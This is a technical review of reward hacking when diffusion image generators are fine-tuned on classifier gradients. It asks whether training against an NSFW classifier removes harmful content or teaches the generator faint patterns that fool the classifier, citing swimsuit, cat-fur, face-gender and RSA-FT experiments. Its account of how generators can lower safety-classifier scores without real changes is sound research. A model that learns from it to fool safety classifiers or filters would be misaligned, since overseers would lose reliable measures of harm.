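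Unlike these networks, a diffusion model has to draw the picture as well as the pattern, which makes its job harder. But at the last denoising step its input is a nearly finished picture, so it could in principle fit the pattern to that picture instead of using the same pattern for every picture. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to find a universal pattern.

Some evidence from diffusion models suggests that changes learned in fine-tuning carry over to other subjects. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator for human preference on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, and the style it learned also appeared in pictures of other subjects. That style was visible, unlike a hidden pattern, but the same weights would have to store either one.

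Clark and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in DRaFT-LV by calculating the reward's pixel gradient once per picture and reusing it for the re-noised copies, but training became unstable. They suspect that the gradient differed too much between copies of almost the same picture. If so, a pattern that raises the reward on one picture may do little on another.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) examined generators that others had trained, by different methods, to stop producing nudity. For prompts that produced no nudity with one particular starting noise, changing only the noise brought nudity back in up to 55% of the pictures. If content removal can fail when the starting noise changes, so can a hidden pattern. But in a safety run, a pattern that works on half of the pictures would still lower the average score.

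### What the score leaves out

A safety classifier reduces a picture to one number. Suppose an empty field, a clothed person and a naked person with a faint pattern all have a harm logit of −3. All three are equally good results under the fine-tuning objective, which contains only the average score. No term rewards the generator for changing the harmful content or for keeping the harmless content.

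An ordinary nudity classifier receives only the picture, but some other rewards also take the prompt into account. One is the preference score HPSv2, which should give lower scores to a generator that draws an empty field for every prompt.

Adding a penalty for departing from the original generator could make the problem worse for a safety score, at least in theory. Clark and colleagues tried such a penalty with a preference reward, using the squared difference between the noise predictions of the old and new networks. Adding clothes changes these predictions much more than adding a faint pattern does, so among the ways to reach a given harm score, the penalty is lowest for the one that alters the picture least. Nobody seems to have tested this with a safety classifier.

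The classifier's training data are another weak point. Developers train safety classifiers on pictures that people or generators have already made, and don't normally include pictures optimised to get a low score. A neural network doesn't reliably become less confident when an image is unlike those it was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 93%. A safety classifier could likewise be confident that an unfamiliar kind of picture is harmless.

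Even a generator's normal output is partly unlike the images some of these classifiers were trained on. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled images, both real and AI-generated. The table gives F1 scores on sexual content for the four conventional classifiers that cover it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed images and false alarms.

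| Classifier | Training images | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW_Detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

The pattern is consistent with a mismatch between training and use, but the two sets of images also differ in subject and in how hard they are to judge. Qu and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as unsafe.

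Qu and colleagues found that classifiers often missed nudity in AI-generated pictures with an artistic style, and often failed on AI-generated grids of several small pictures. To test the effect of these two features, they took real images that the classifiers had flagged correctly and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings or had more and more tiles. After removing the versions whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the number of tiles rose.

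This test is small, but it shows that the score can be lowered without an adversarial pattern. For example, a generator trained against NudeNet might learn to draw its nudes as oil paintings, which anyone looking at the images would notice. A team that wanted to remove nudity would still have failed, although Qu and colleagues point out that people disagree on whether artistic nudity is unsafe.

### How easily small changes mislead safety classifiers

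Qu and colleagues also tested safety classifiers against image changes tailored to mislead them. They limited each change to 0.01 of the pixel range, about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image, and used only images that the classifier had originally classified correctly. All the classifiers they attacked were vulnerable. Those built on large vision-language models, which can describe and discuss pictures, were more resistant than conventional ones. Classifiers trained without a pretrained model, such as NudeNet, were the most vulnerable. Most classifiers were easier to mislead on AI-generated images than on real ones.

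*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found the same weakness in the NSFW detector from LAION, which publishes large image datasets. Many safety classifiers are built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. A detector built on a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial changes was much more robust. Rejecting pictures that either detector flagged kept or improved accuracy on unsafe pictures but produced more false alarms on safe ones. The paper presents this as a proof of concept.

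A classifier can be resilient to random noise and still be very sensitive to tailored changes of the same size, as the linear example shows. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested how noise affects NudeNet's scores because they use those scores, though not its gradients, to guide their own training method. The average confidence on clean pictures was 0.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered it to 0.68, and noise of 0.15 lowered it to 0.25. They describe the classifier as highly resilient to moderate distortion, which is fair for their purpose. But even the 0.05 noise is several times as large as the changes that Qu and colleagues allowed, assuming the same pixel scale.

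In all of these measurements, researchers changed finished pictures directly. The results show that safety classifiers have the exploitable directions the argument requires, but not that fine-tuning would find them. Fine-tuning can change pixels only through the generator's weights, which allows a much narrower range of changes than direct editing.

### What works against a hidden pattern

Someone who attacks a picture directly can change every pixel value at will. Fine-tuning can change the pixels only through the generator's weights, and this alters which changes come most easily. Let $g$ be the classifier's pixel gradient and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the trainable weights. By the chain rule, one small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the picture by approximately

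$$\Delta v \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g.$$

The factor $JJ^\top$ amplifies changes that the generator makes easily and suppresses those that it can hardly make.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the classifier's gradient has a component of 1 along a faint pattern and 0.1 along "more clothing". In a direct attack on the pixels, the pattern accounts for 99% of the fall in the score, because each direction contributes in proportion to the square of its component. In fine-tuning, the contributions also depend on how easily the generator's weights can move the picture in each direction. If a weight change of a given size can move the picture ten times as far towards clothing as towards the pattern, the two directions contribute equally to the fall in the score, and the picture moves ten times as far towards clothing. A generator that draws clothes easily and faint patterns with difficulty could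 therefore learn real changes from the same gradient that produces an adversarial example in a direct attack. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a safety classifier, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning usually produces mostly real changes or mostly adversarial patterns.

In a latent diffusion model, the frozen decoder is one obstacle to producing adversarial patterns. A 512 by 512 image has 48 times as many values as its latent, so the decoder cannot produce most possible pixel patterns. The relevant ratio is smaller, though, because the classifier receives the image shrunk to 224 by 224, which has only about nine times as many values as the latent.

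If the classifier's gradient had no relation to the directions that the decoder can produce, about a ninth of its squared length, or a third of its length, would lie along those directions. The pattern in the linear example would then need to be about three times as strong, roughly 3/255 per value instead of 1/255, which most people still wouldn't notice. The real fraction could be much higher or lower, since the decoder's directions are far from random. Its developers trained it to rebuild natural pictures, so it may be poor at producing the noise-like patterns that fool many classifiers. But if a hundred well-chosen directions are enough to fool an object classifier on a good share of images, 16,384 is not obviously too few.

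Another experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that the decoder can produce a good deal of fine texture. They trained a generator to make pictures that JPEG compresses badly, with the decoder frozen as usual. The pictures filled with intricate detail, and longer training produced strong high-frequency texture and destroyed much of their content. An adversarial pattern would have to be fainter and more exact, but the decoder can produce the kind of detail it would need.

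LoRA restricts the generator further. With an inner dimension of 8, each layer can only add mixtures of the same eight vectors to its original output, at every location in the picture. These additions have to build on features that already vary across the picture, such as the locations of skin and background, so the layer can't add an arbitrary pattern point by point. This probably makes it easier to learn a texture that appears wherever a certain feature does than a fixed pattern at exact pixel positions. The cat-like fur that Clark and colleagues saw on other animals is an example of such a texture. Still, a generator has many layers and runs 50 times per picture, so it is less restricted overall than any single layer. A pattern that works on nearly all pictures may also be simple enough for low-rank weights to learn.

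Adversarial examples are hard to see because researchers cap the size of the perturbation. The fine-tuning objective has no such cap, and neither the decoder nor LoRA keeps a pattern faint. If strengthening a skin texture keeps lowering the score, training will keep strengthening it until something else stops it. An artifact that starts out invisible may therefore become visible in a long run. This argument rests on the form of the objective, but it suggests that a team is more likely to end up with odd-looking skin than with an artifact nobody can see.

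The risk of artifacts may also depend on the prompt. Clark and colleagues recommend safety fine-tuning especially for ambiguous prompts, such as "swimsuit", for which the original model can already draw either a person or just the garment. Training then only has to make an existing kind of picture more common. But when a prompt explicitly asks for a naked person, the generator has to learn to disregard part of it, which conflicts with its original training to match pictures to text. If artifacts appear, they are more likely to appear with explicit prompts, so a test that uses only ambiguous prompts could miss them.

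A single run can also produce real changes first and artifacts later. When the reward is the negative logit, it can always increase, even after the generator has learned to draw people clothed. Training may then add patterns to images that are already harmless. The patterns are harmless too, but they lower the classifier's score more than the change in content alone would, so the final score exaggerates how much safer the generator has become.

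## What happened when generators were trained on a safety classifier or another recognition model?

The best-known attempt to train a generator on an NSFW classifier's gradient changed what the images showed, from people in swimsuits to swimsuits laid flat. Clark and colleagues describe the run in one paragraph of an appendix. They don't name the classifier, and they report no harm scores, no check with a held-out classifier and no test for hidden patterns. Judging by their general description of their settings, it was one of their small runs.

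The description is short, but it shows that training a small set of LoRA weights on a classifier's gradient, passed back through the decoder and the denoising network, can replace the subject of a picture. The change from a person to an empty garment is visible without a second classifier.

The new pictures could still contain a pattern that lowers the score further. The original model usually drew people, but it presumably produced an occasional flat swimsuit. If the classifier gave those a much higher harm score than the fine-tuned model's flat swimsuits, the difference would have to come from something other than the subject. Clark and colleagues don't report this comparison.

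This was also an easy case because the prompt was ambiguous, and a person in a swimsuit is not very harmful, so the run is weak evidence of what would happen with explicit prompts. The change went further than many developers would want, since someone who types "swimsuit" may reasonably hope to see a person wearing one.

Clark and colleagues expect developers to combine this kind of training with refusing risky prompts and filtering finished pictures. If the filter is built on the classifier used in training, an adversarial pattern that lowers that classifier's score would defeat both the training and the filter.

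### Mice with cat fur

In the cat-texture experiment, Clark and colleagues set the reward against the prompt on purpose. The prompts named a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that ResNet-50 assigned to the class "cat":

$$r = \log p_{\text{cat}}, \qquad p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{cat}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_k$ is the classifier's logit for class $k$. The derivative of this reward with respect to the cat logit is $1 - p_{\text{cat}}$. It is 0.99 while the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1%, and only 0.01 once the probability reaches 99%. The pressure to change the picture therefore fades as the classifier becomes confident.

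The animals gained cat-like fur but mostly kept their shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of such classifiers to rely heavily on texture. The fading gradient fits that explanation. If fur alone brings the cat probability close to 1, giving a mouse the outline of a cat can add hardly any reward.

What I find harder to explain is that anything visible appeared at all.

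By adjusting the starting noise, Dou and colleagues showed that slight changes easily mislead ResNet-50. If the gradient favours the smallest change that works, the generator should have learned a change less visible than fur.

Three differences between the experiments could account for this, though no experiment has separated their effects. Unlike Dou and colleagues, Clark and colleagues set no cap on the change, had to find one set of weights that worked for all starting noise, and sent the gradient through a frozen decoder.

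The fur is only mild evidence that fine-tuned weights produce natural-looking textures more readily than faint patterns. Clark and colleagues show a few examples and give no success rate. There could also be a faint pattern underneath the fur, and nobody has measured how much of the cat probability comes from the fur.

### Objects added and removed

NudeNet is an object detector, so runs that use detectors as rewards are closer in form to a safety run than the cat experiment is. Clark and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a detector that takes any text query and draws a scored box around each matching object. They prompted the generator for a farmers' market, queried the detector for "a person" and "people", and trained the generator to lower the detector's output. A reward based on the sum of the scores and one based on the area of the boxes both worked well. Most of the pictures had people in the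 background before training, and all of them contained only vegetables afterwards.

Training with the same reward but the opposite sign adds objects to the images. For the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and the query "strawberry", the bowls contained more and more strawberries as training went on.

In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) applied direct reward gradients to video generators using a method called VADER. One of their rewards used YOLOS, a detector trained on 118,000 labelled images. The reward was one minus the detector's confidence that a frame contained a book. The fine-tuned generator replaced books with other objects, such as a blanket or bread.

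The book-removal result may be more relevant to safety than the market scene. A farmers' market without people still fits its prompt, but one prompt set in the VADER experiments describes scenes such as books next to cups. If the book-removal run used those prompts, the generator learned to change the image's content and ignore part of the prompt, as it would have to in a safety run on explicit prompts.

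The published examples from all three runs support the scores, since the people and books are gone and the strawberries are present. But these are small selections, and neither paper reports a count or a check with a second detector. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare videos, with 100 responses per question, but only for a generator trained on a human-preference score.

### Captions, actions and texture

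A reward can also measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Clark and colleagues briefly trained on CLIP's similarity score with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The score rose, but the quality of the pictures degraded after many updates. The original model drew this scene faithfully less than half of the time, so it had room to improve. They don't report whether the trained model drew it faithfully more often, so it isn't clear how much of the higher score reflected a better match.

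The VADER experiments included a similar reward for actions. The reward was the probability that VideoMAE, a network that classifies whole clips into a fixed set of actions, assigned to the action named in the prompt. The average reward on the training prompts rose from 0.14 to 0.79. For "A person eating donuts", the fine-tuned generator made the person's face clearer and put sprinkles on the donut. VideoMAE had often labelled the earlier clips as baking cookies. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the colours and sprinkles, which make a donut easier to tell from a cookie.

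Sprinkles are real content that any viewer can see, but they don't make the eating more convincing, so a semantic change can raise a score without doing much for the task. The 0.79 figure also comes from the classifier that supplied the gradient, and there is no second action classifier or human judgement to compare it with.

Prabhudesai and colleagues present their short gradient chain, which covers only one denoising step, as a protection against over-optimisation. A short chain is probably not enough protection on its own. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, one-step chains raised the reward much faster than full chains did, and the cat-fur result shows that direct gradients can exploit a classifier's bias towards texture.

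The JPEG experiment from the previous section rewarded fine detail directly. Clark and colleagues compressed each picture to a quarter of its size, restored it, and rewarded the difference:

$$r = \|x_0 - d(c(x_0))\|_2^2,$$

where $x_0$ here is the decoded picture, $c$ is compression and $d$ is decompression. JPEG discards fine detail, so a picture full of detail earns a high reward. After long training, the texture came at the expense of the content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. The run fooled no model, though, since fine detail is exactly what the reward measures.

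### Faces that a classifier labels with the wrong gender

The published result closest to the safety concern comes from work on fairness. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the gradients of classifiers that predict gender and race from a face. Their goal was to make it generate a more even mix of people for prompts that name an occupation. They treated gender as binary and acknowledged the limits of doing so.

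Gender bias here is the difference between the share of pictures classified as male and the share classified as female. The original generator averaged 0.67 across occupations, meaning that about five in six pictures of a given occupation showed the same gender.

The problem in this setting is the mix of pictures rather than any single picture, so the method first has to decide which pictures should change. For a batch from one prompt, it draws as many random target genders as there are pictures, from an even distribution, and assigns them so that the classifier's probabilities have to change as little as possible in total. It repeats this many times and averages the assignments to get a probability of each target for each picture. A picture receives a target only if that target's probability reaches a threshold.

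Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 and a threshold of 0.8 for gender. The ten pictures that the classifier rates most female receive the target "female", the ten it rates most male receive "male", and the middle four receive no target. If the classifier initially labels only four of the 24 faces as female, six of the faces it labels as male must change to female, and these are the six with the lowest male scores.

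This rule avoids unnecessary changes, but it also selects the faces that need the smallest shift in the classifier's output. That may make it easier to meet the target without changing how the face looks to a person.

The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the assigned targets. The second uses CLIP and DINO (a network trained on images without text) to compare each picture with the one the original generator makes from the same noise. The third keeps each face close to the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

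The weight on the second part, the penalty, depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, it is 8 for pictures that already match their target. For the others, it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. The generator is therefore much freer to alter a face that doesn't match its target than one that does.

Shen and colleagues approximate the gradient through the denoising steps by dropping the product of Jacobians, much as DRTune does, and giving every step equal weight. They also vary the number of steps between 19 and 23 to avoid overfitting. In a preliminary test with the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 updates.

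For the final measurements, they trained separate gender and race classifiers and used 50 occupations that were absent from training. Their main version trains LoRA weights in the text encoder and leaves the denoising network (a U-Net) unchanged. It lowered gender bias from 0.67 to 0.23, roughly a 62 to 38 split. When they trained for gender and race together, gender bias fell to 0.16 and racial bias, an average of the differences between four groups, fell from 0.42 to 0.09.

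They then compared versions that train different parts of the generator. In the table, a similarity of 1 would mean no difference, as measured by CLIP or DINO, between the new picture and the picture the original generator made from the same noise.

| Part trained | Gender bias | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five vectors added to the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
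| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

On these numbers, training the U-Net looks like the best compromise, because it reduces bias about as much as training the text encoder does and changes the pictures far less. But when Shen and colleagues looked at the faces, they found that the skin texture sometimes deteriorated. The generator had also become better at fooling the classifier, which predicted one gender for faces that still looked like the other.

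They therefore recommend training the prompt vectors or the text encoder. They reason that this encourages the generator to change its overall depiction of a person, whereas training the U-Net lets it manipulate low-level pixels to signal a gender.

This is the failure a safety team would worry about, and it arose unintentionally, whereas the reward in the cat experiment contradicted the prompt by design. In this study, the researchers wanted real changes to the faces and added two penalties to keep the pictures natural, but some faces still changed the classifier's output without looking different to a person.

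The evidence for this is limited, however, because only the lead author judged the faces, and the paper gives examples without saying how many there were. Perceived gender is also harder to judge than nudity, particularly in a face that mixes features. When Shen and colleagues trained on occupations, sports and other descriptions at once, they noticed more faces that blended male and female characteristics. These blends are changes in content, though perhaps not the intended ones.

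It also isn't clear which classifier made the mistaken predictions in the examples. If it was the one used in training, the separately trained classifier may have labeled those faces correctly, and the bias of 0.22 could be accurate. If it was the separate one, the artifact had carried over to a classifier not used in training, and 0.22 would overstate the improvement by an amount that depends on how many faces that classifier got wrong.

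The high similarity scores also have two possible explanations. The generator may have fooled the classifier, which doesn't require changing the pictures much, or it may have changed only the face and left the clothes and background alone.

I argued earlier that penalizing departures from the original generator might favour artifacts over real changes. The U-Net result is consistent with that, since the training loss included such a penalty. But it doesn't test the idea, because the comparison changes which part of the generator is trained and doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

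Nobody isolated the pattern that misled the classifier. It may have been the damaged skin texture, which was visible, or something unrelated to it. The examples show that the classifier and a human viewer disagreed, but they don't show that the cause was imperceptible.

Training the text encoder also had side effects. On general prompts, Shen and colleagues saw an unnatural texture on one face and more noise in some cartoons. They caution that this was again the lead author's impression of a limited set of pictures, and that the original generator sometimes produces unnatural pictures too.

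### What nobody has demonstrated

There is no known published case of a generator learning from the gradient of an NSFW or other harm classifier to keep harmful content and hide it from the classifier with an imperceptible pattern, though one may exist in less well-known work. Like the swimsuit run, *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) uses a safety reward. It proposes a way to fine-tune generators region by region and includes training against "oversexualization".

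Researchers have also done little systematic work on the wider problem of reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier papers mention it only briefly, as something that happened during training. Lamba and colleagues list safety training that withstands adversarial pressure among the field's open challenges.

In tests of *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), a reward-based method of safety training, the nudity detector NudeNet's detections on 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate pictures fell from 646 to 15. The drop may well reflect a real improvement, but the count alone can't distinguish clothed figures from naked ones that NudeNet misses.

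The table sorts the runs by the outcome that the published descriptions and examples support.

| Run | Source of the reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swimsuits (Clark and colleagues) | NSFW classifier | Semantic change |
| Market without people, bowls with strawberries (Clark and colleagues) | OWL-ViT | Semantic change |
| Books replaced in videos (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | YOLOS | Semantic change |
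| Eating donuts (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | VideoMAE | Semantic change, partly beside the point |
| Bears, dogs and mice as cats (Clark and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Visible artifact |
| Raccoon washing dishes (Clark and colleagues) | CLIP | Visible loss of quality; change in content not reported |
| Pictures that compress badly (Clark and colleagues) | JPEG error | Added detail, then visible texture; no classifier to fool |
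| Faces, text encoder trained (Shen and colleagues) | Face classifiers | Mostly semantic change, with some unnatural texture |
| Faces, U-Net trained (Shen and colleagues) | Face classifiers | Some faces misled the classifier; visibility of the cause unknown |

None of the runs clearly produced imperceptible artifacts. This is weak evidence that such artifacts don't occur, because none of these papers reports a test designed to find them. Any of the pictures that changed visibly could also contain a faint pattern.

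The clear semantic changes mostly involve whole objects, such as a person, a book or a strawberry. The artifacts appeared where two classes share a shape and differ in finer detail, such as cats and dogs or men's and women's faces. Nudity may be closer to these cases, since a naked body and a clothed one can have the same pose and outline and differ mainly in surface. This is only a guess based on few runs, but it is a reason not to treat the swimsuit result as typical.

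## Is reward hacking in these methods an adversarial attack in the strict sense?

Kim and Sim conclude that reward hacking under direct reward gradients is a form of adversarial attack. Their experiments show that when a reward model is more sensitive to small pixel changes, other reward models tend to give the pictures lower scores, and that a training method designed to reduce this sensitivity gives better scores. The experiments don't show an adversarial attack in the strict sense, in which the generator raises the reward with changes to its pictures that are too small for anyone to notice. This is the fullest test of the question, but it uses rewards that predict human preference, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a safety classifier.

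The pictures also don't fit the strict sense well, because the damage in published examples is easy to see. Kim and Sim's examples include distorted text and malformed body parts. *GARDO* (2025) uses the word "adversarial" for solutions that exploit a reward model with extreme saturation or visual noise, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes unrealistic, artifact-heavy pictures under a wide range of rewards. None of these papers isolates an imperceptible pattern.

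### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim's hypothesis is that a reward model agrees best with people where its score changes slowly from one picture to a slightly different one. Where the score changes fast, a generator can gain reward through changes that improve nothing. They measure this with reward sharpness, which is how far the reward falls when a picture moves a small distance in the worst direction:

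$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a generated picture and $\rho$ is the largest distance it may move. An exact search for the minimum would be slow, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ against the gradient:

$$S \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

For a small radius, this is close to $\rho$ times the average length of the pixel gradient. A high value means that a small change could move the reward a lot, but not that the generator has made one.

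To test the hypothesis, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K on HPSv2 and measured sharpness throughout training. In place of human ratings, they used PickScore and ImageReward, two other networks that predict human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Sharpness and picture quality both drift during training, and two quantities that drift steadily will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The number of updates might have correlated with PickScore just as well. A more informative test would be to take many pictures from the same point in training and check whether the sharper ones look worse, but Kim and Sim don't report one. They also prefer the one-step formula partly because it correlates best with quality, so the correlations are probably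 somewhat stronger than they would have been with a measure chosen in advance.

Kim and Sim acknowledge that comparing scores from reward models used as judges is meaningful only if the models have different weaknesses. If the same pattern raises the HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward scores, the hacking will go unnoticed.

A falling score can also mislead. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone. After 400 updates, CLIP similarity had risen by 7.3% and the human-preference score HPS had fallen by 2.8%. The generator may have fooled CLIP, or its images may have matched the prompts better but looked worse. ICT, a separate measure of how well images match their prompts, rose by 6.2%, which suggests that at least part of the change was a real trade-off.

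### Training on the worst nearby picture

Kim and Sim's remedy, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), leaves the reward model unchanged. Ordinary training raises the reward of the current picture, while RSA-FT raises the reward of the lowest-scoring picture nearby, so a gain counts only if it survives a small unfavourable change to the picture.

1. Generate a picture $x_0$ with the current weights $\theta$, and compute the pixel shift that lowers its reward fastest, $\delta = -\rho\, \nabla_{x_0} r / \|\nabla_{x_0} r\|$.
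2. Compute the weight shift that lowers the reward fastest, $\epsilon_\theta = -\rho_w\, \nabla_\theta r / \|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
3. Generate the picture again from the same noise with the weights $\theta + \epsilon_\theta$, add $\delta$ to it, and score the result.
4. Compute the gradient of this score, treating $\epsilon_\theta$ as a constant, and use it to update the original weights.

The full objective is

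$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\, r\big(x_0(x_T, c; \theta + \epsilon_\theta) + \delta,\; c\big)\big].$$

The pixel shift is an adversarial example against the reward model, except that it lowers the reward. The weight shift comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a general technique for finding weights that still work well after small changes. Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01 for both shifts.

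A first-order expansion shows how the pixel shift affects training:

$$\nabla r(x + \delta) \approx \nabla r(x) - \rho\, \nabla \|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of $r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$, the ordinary reward minus a penalty on sharpness. The penalty moves the generator away from pictures where the reward is steep, but it has no effect along a direction in which the reward is equally steep everywhere. For the linear classifier in the earlier example, the pixel gradient is the same at every picture, so the pixel shift would not change how strongly training favors the hidden pattern.

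The radius is also very small. If the distance is measured over all the values of a 512 by 512 colour image on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of length 0.01 changes a typical value by about 1/350 of one 8-bit step. A shift that small should alter the gradient noticeably only if the reward's slope changes very abruptly. Preference models may behave like that around generated images, or Kim and Sim may scale the images differently. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the pixel shift could have the large effects they report.

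### The scores with and without the remedy

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four direct reward-gradient methods, all trained on HPSv2. The table gives the average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPD prompts, the test set that accompanies HPSv2.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (trained reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
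| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 or 1.452 |

The paper gives two values for the last cell. Its main table has 1.452, but its text and a later table have 0.903, which fits the other results better. Some of the printed gains are also wrong. The HPSv2.1 gains for Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, repeat those for SDXL, and one is printed as 1.45 although the scores differ by only 0.21.

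AlignProp is the only method in the table with a sign of reward hacking. It raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, although ImageReward rose. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. On the DrawBench prompts, PickScore fell by 0.06 under DRaFT-LV and by 0.04 under AlignProp, while ImageReward rose under both. ReFL and DRTune raised all three scores by a wide margin on both sets of prompts without any remedy for reward hacking.

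### Less hacking or better optimisation?

A generator that exploits its reward should have a high trained reward but produce poor pictures. But AlignProp had the lowest trained reward of any fine-tuned model in the table. Plain ReFL, which has no protection against sharpness, outscored the combination of AlignProp and RSA-FT on all three measures. The AlignProp run looks more like one that trained badly than one that found an adversarial shortcut, which fits the slow progress Wu and colleagues saw with AlignProp in their two-hour comparison.

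RSA-FT may therefore help mainly because it optimises better. It raised the trained reward for all four methods, and the other scores may have risen with it only because the three reward models mostly agree. It also generates each picture and computes its gradient about twice per update. Kim and Sim kept each method's original number of updates, so the runs with RSA-FT probably used about twice the computation.

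The adversarial explanation can also account for a higher trained reward. If adversarial directions differ from image to image, a generator that follows them will gain little on new prompts. Removing them could leave a gradient that generalizes better, which would raise the trained reward on the test prompts along with the other measures.

Kim and Sim also tested each shift by itself. For AlignProp, the pixel shift brought HPSv2.1 to 30.98 and PickScore to 21.22, and the weight shift brought them to 31.56 and 21.43. The weight shift did slightly better even though only the pixel shift directly targets the reward model's sensitivity to pixels. This slightly favours the optimisation explanation, but changing the weights also changes the image, so Kim and Sim regard both shifts as ways to flatten the reward. For DRTune, either shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, which contradicts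 their statement that each component improves every score.

The strongest sign that RSA-FT does more than improve optimisation is a small test with DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3. With the pixel shift alone and a radius of 0.001, the trained reward was almost unchanged (31.29, compared with 31.31 without the shift), while PickScore rose from 22.33 to 22.39 and ImageReward from 1.162 to 1.185. Less reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the differences are tiny, and the tables have no error bars.

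Kim and Sim compare runs that end at different trained rewards. Comparing generators at the same trained reward would separate the two explanations much better. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for another family of methods in *Explore or Converge?*, training each generator until its aesthetic score is close to 6.0 before comparing the other scores.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures made with and without RSA-FT. They report that participants preferred the RSA-FT version 57% to 68% of the time, both for looks and for how well it matched the prompt. They caution that the study is too small for definitive conclusions. It also covered only ReFL and DRTune on two newer generators, not the AlignProp run with the clearest sign of hacking. Because participants compared pictures from two fine-tuned models, their answers don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning had made the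 pictures worse than the original model's.

### Saturated colours and fine noise on FLUX

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observed artifacts that look more like what the adversarial explanation predicts. They trained FLUX.1-dev on the gradient of HPSv3, a later preference model in the same series as HPSv2. FLUX.1-dev uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. When HPSv3 was the only objective, the pictures became oversaturated and developed unnatural high-frequency artifacts.

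If a faint adversarial pattern kept growing during training, one would expect high-frequency noise. Oversaturation has a simpler possible explanation. People may slightly prefer vivid colours, and a reward model trained on their choices may keep rewarding more saturation beyond the level people like. This would be reward hacking, but it wouldn't require the reward model to have any hidden sensitivity to small changes.

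The evidence for reward hacking in this run is mainly in the pictures rather than the scores. Training raised HPSv3 from 8.71 to 12.21. It also raised scores on two benchmarks for following prompts, UniGen-Bench from 51.84 to 58.50 and DPG-Bench from 76.74 to 82.15. Ma and colleagues say that both benchmarks degraded significantly, and the scores are indeed lower than the 62.17 and 84.14 that their own method reached.

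The paper's own method, FAIL, trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from 13,000 pictures made by a stronger model. The discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, so a trick that fools it once may not work for long. Adding FAIL to the HPSv3 training raised the two benchmark scores to 60.88 and 84.49. It also raised the HPSv3 score to 12.94, so this remedy, too, increased the reward it was meant to limit.

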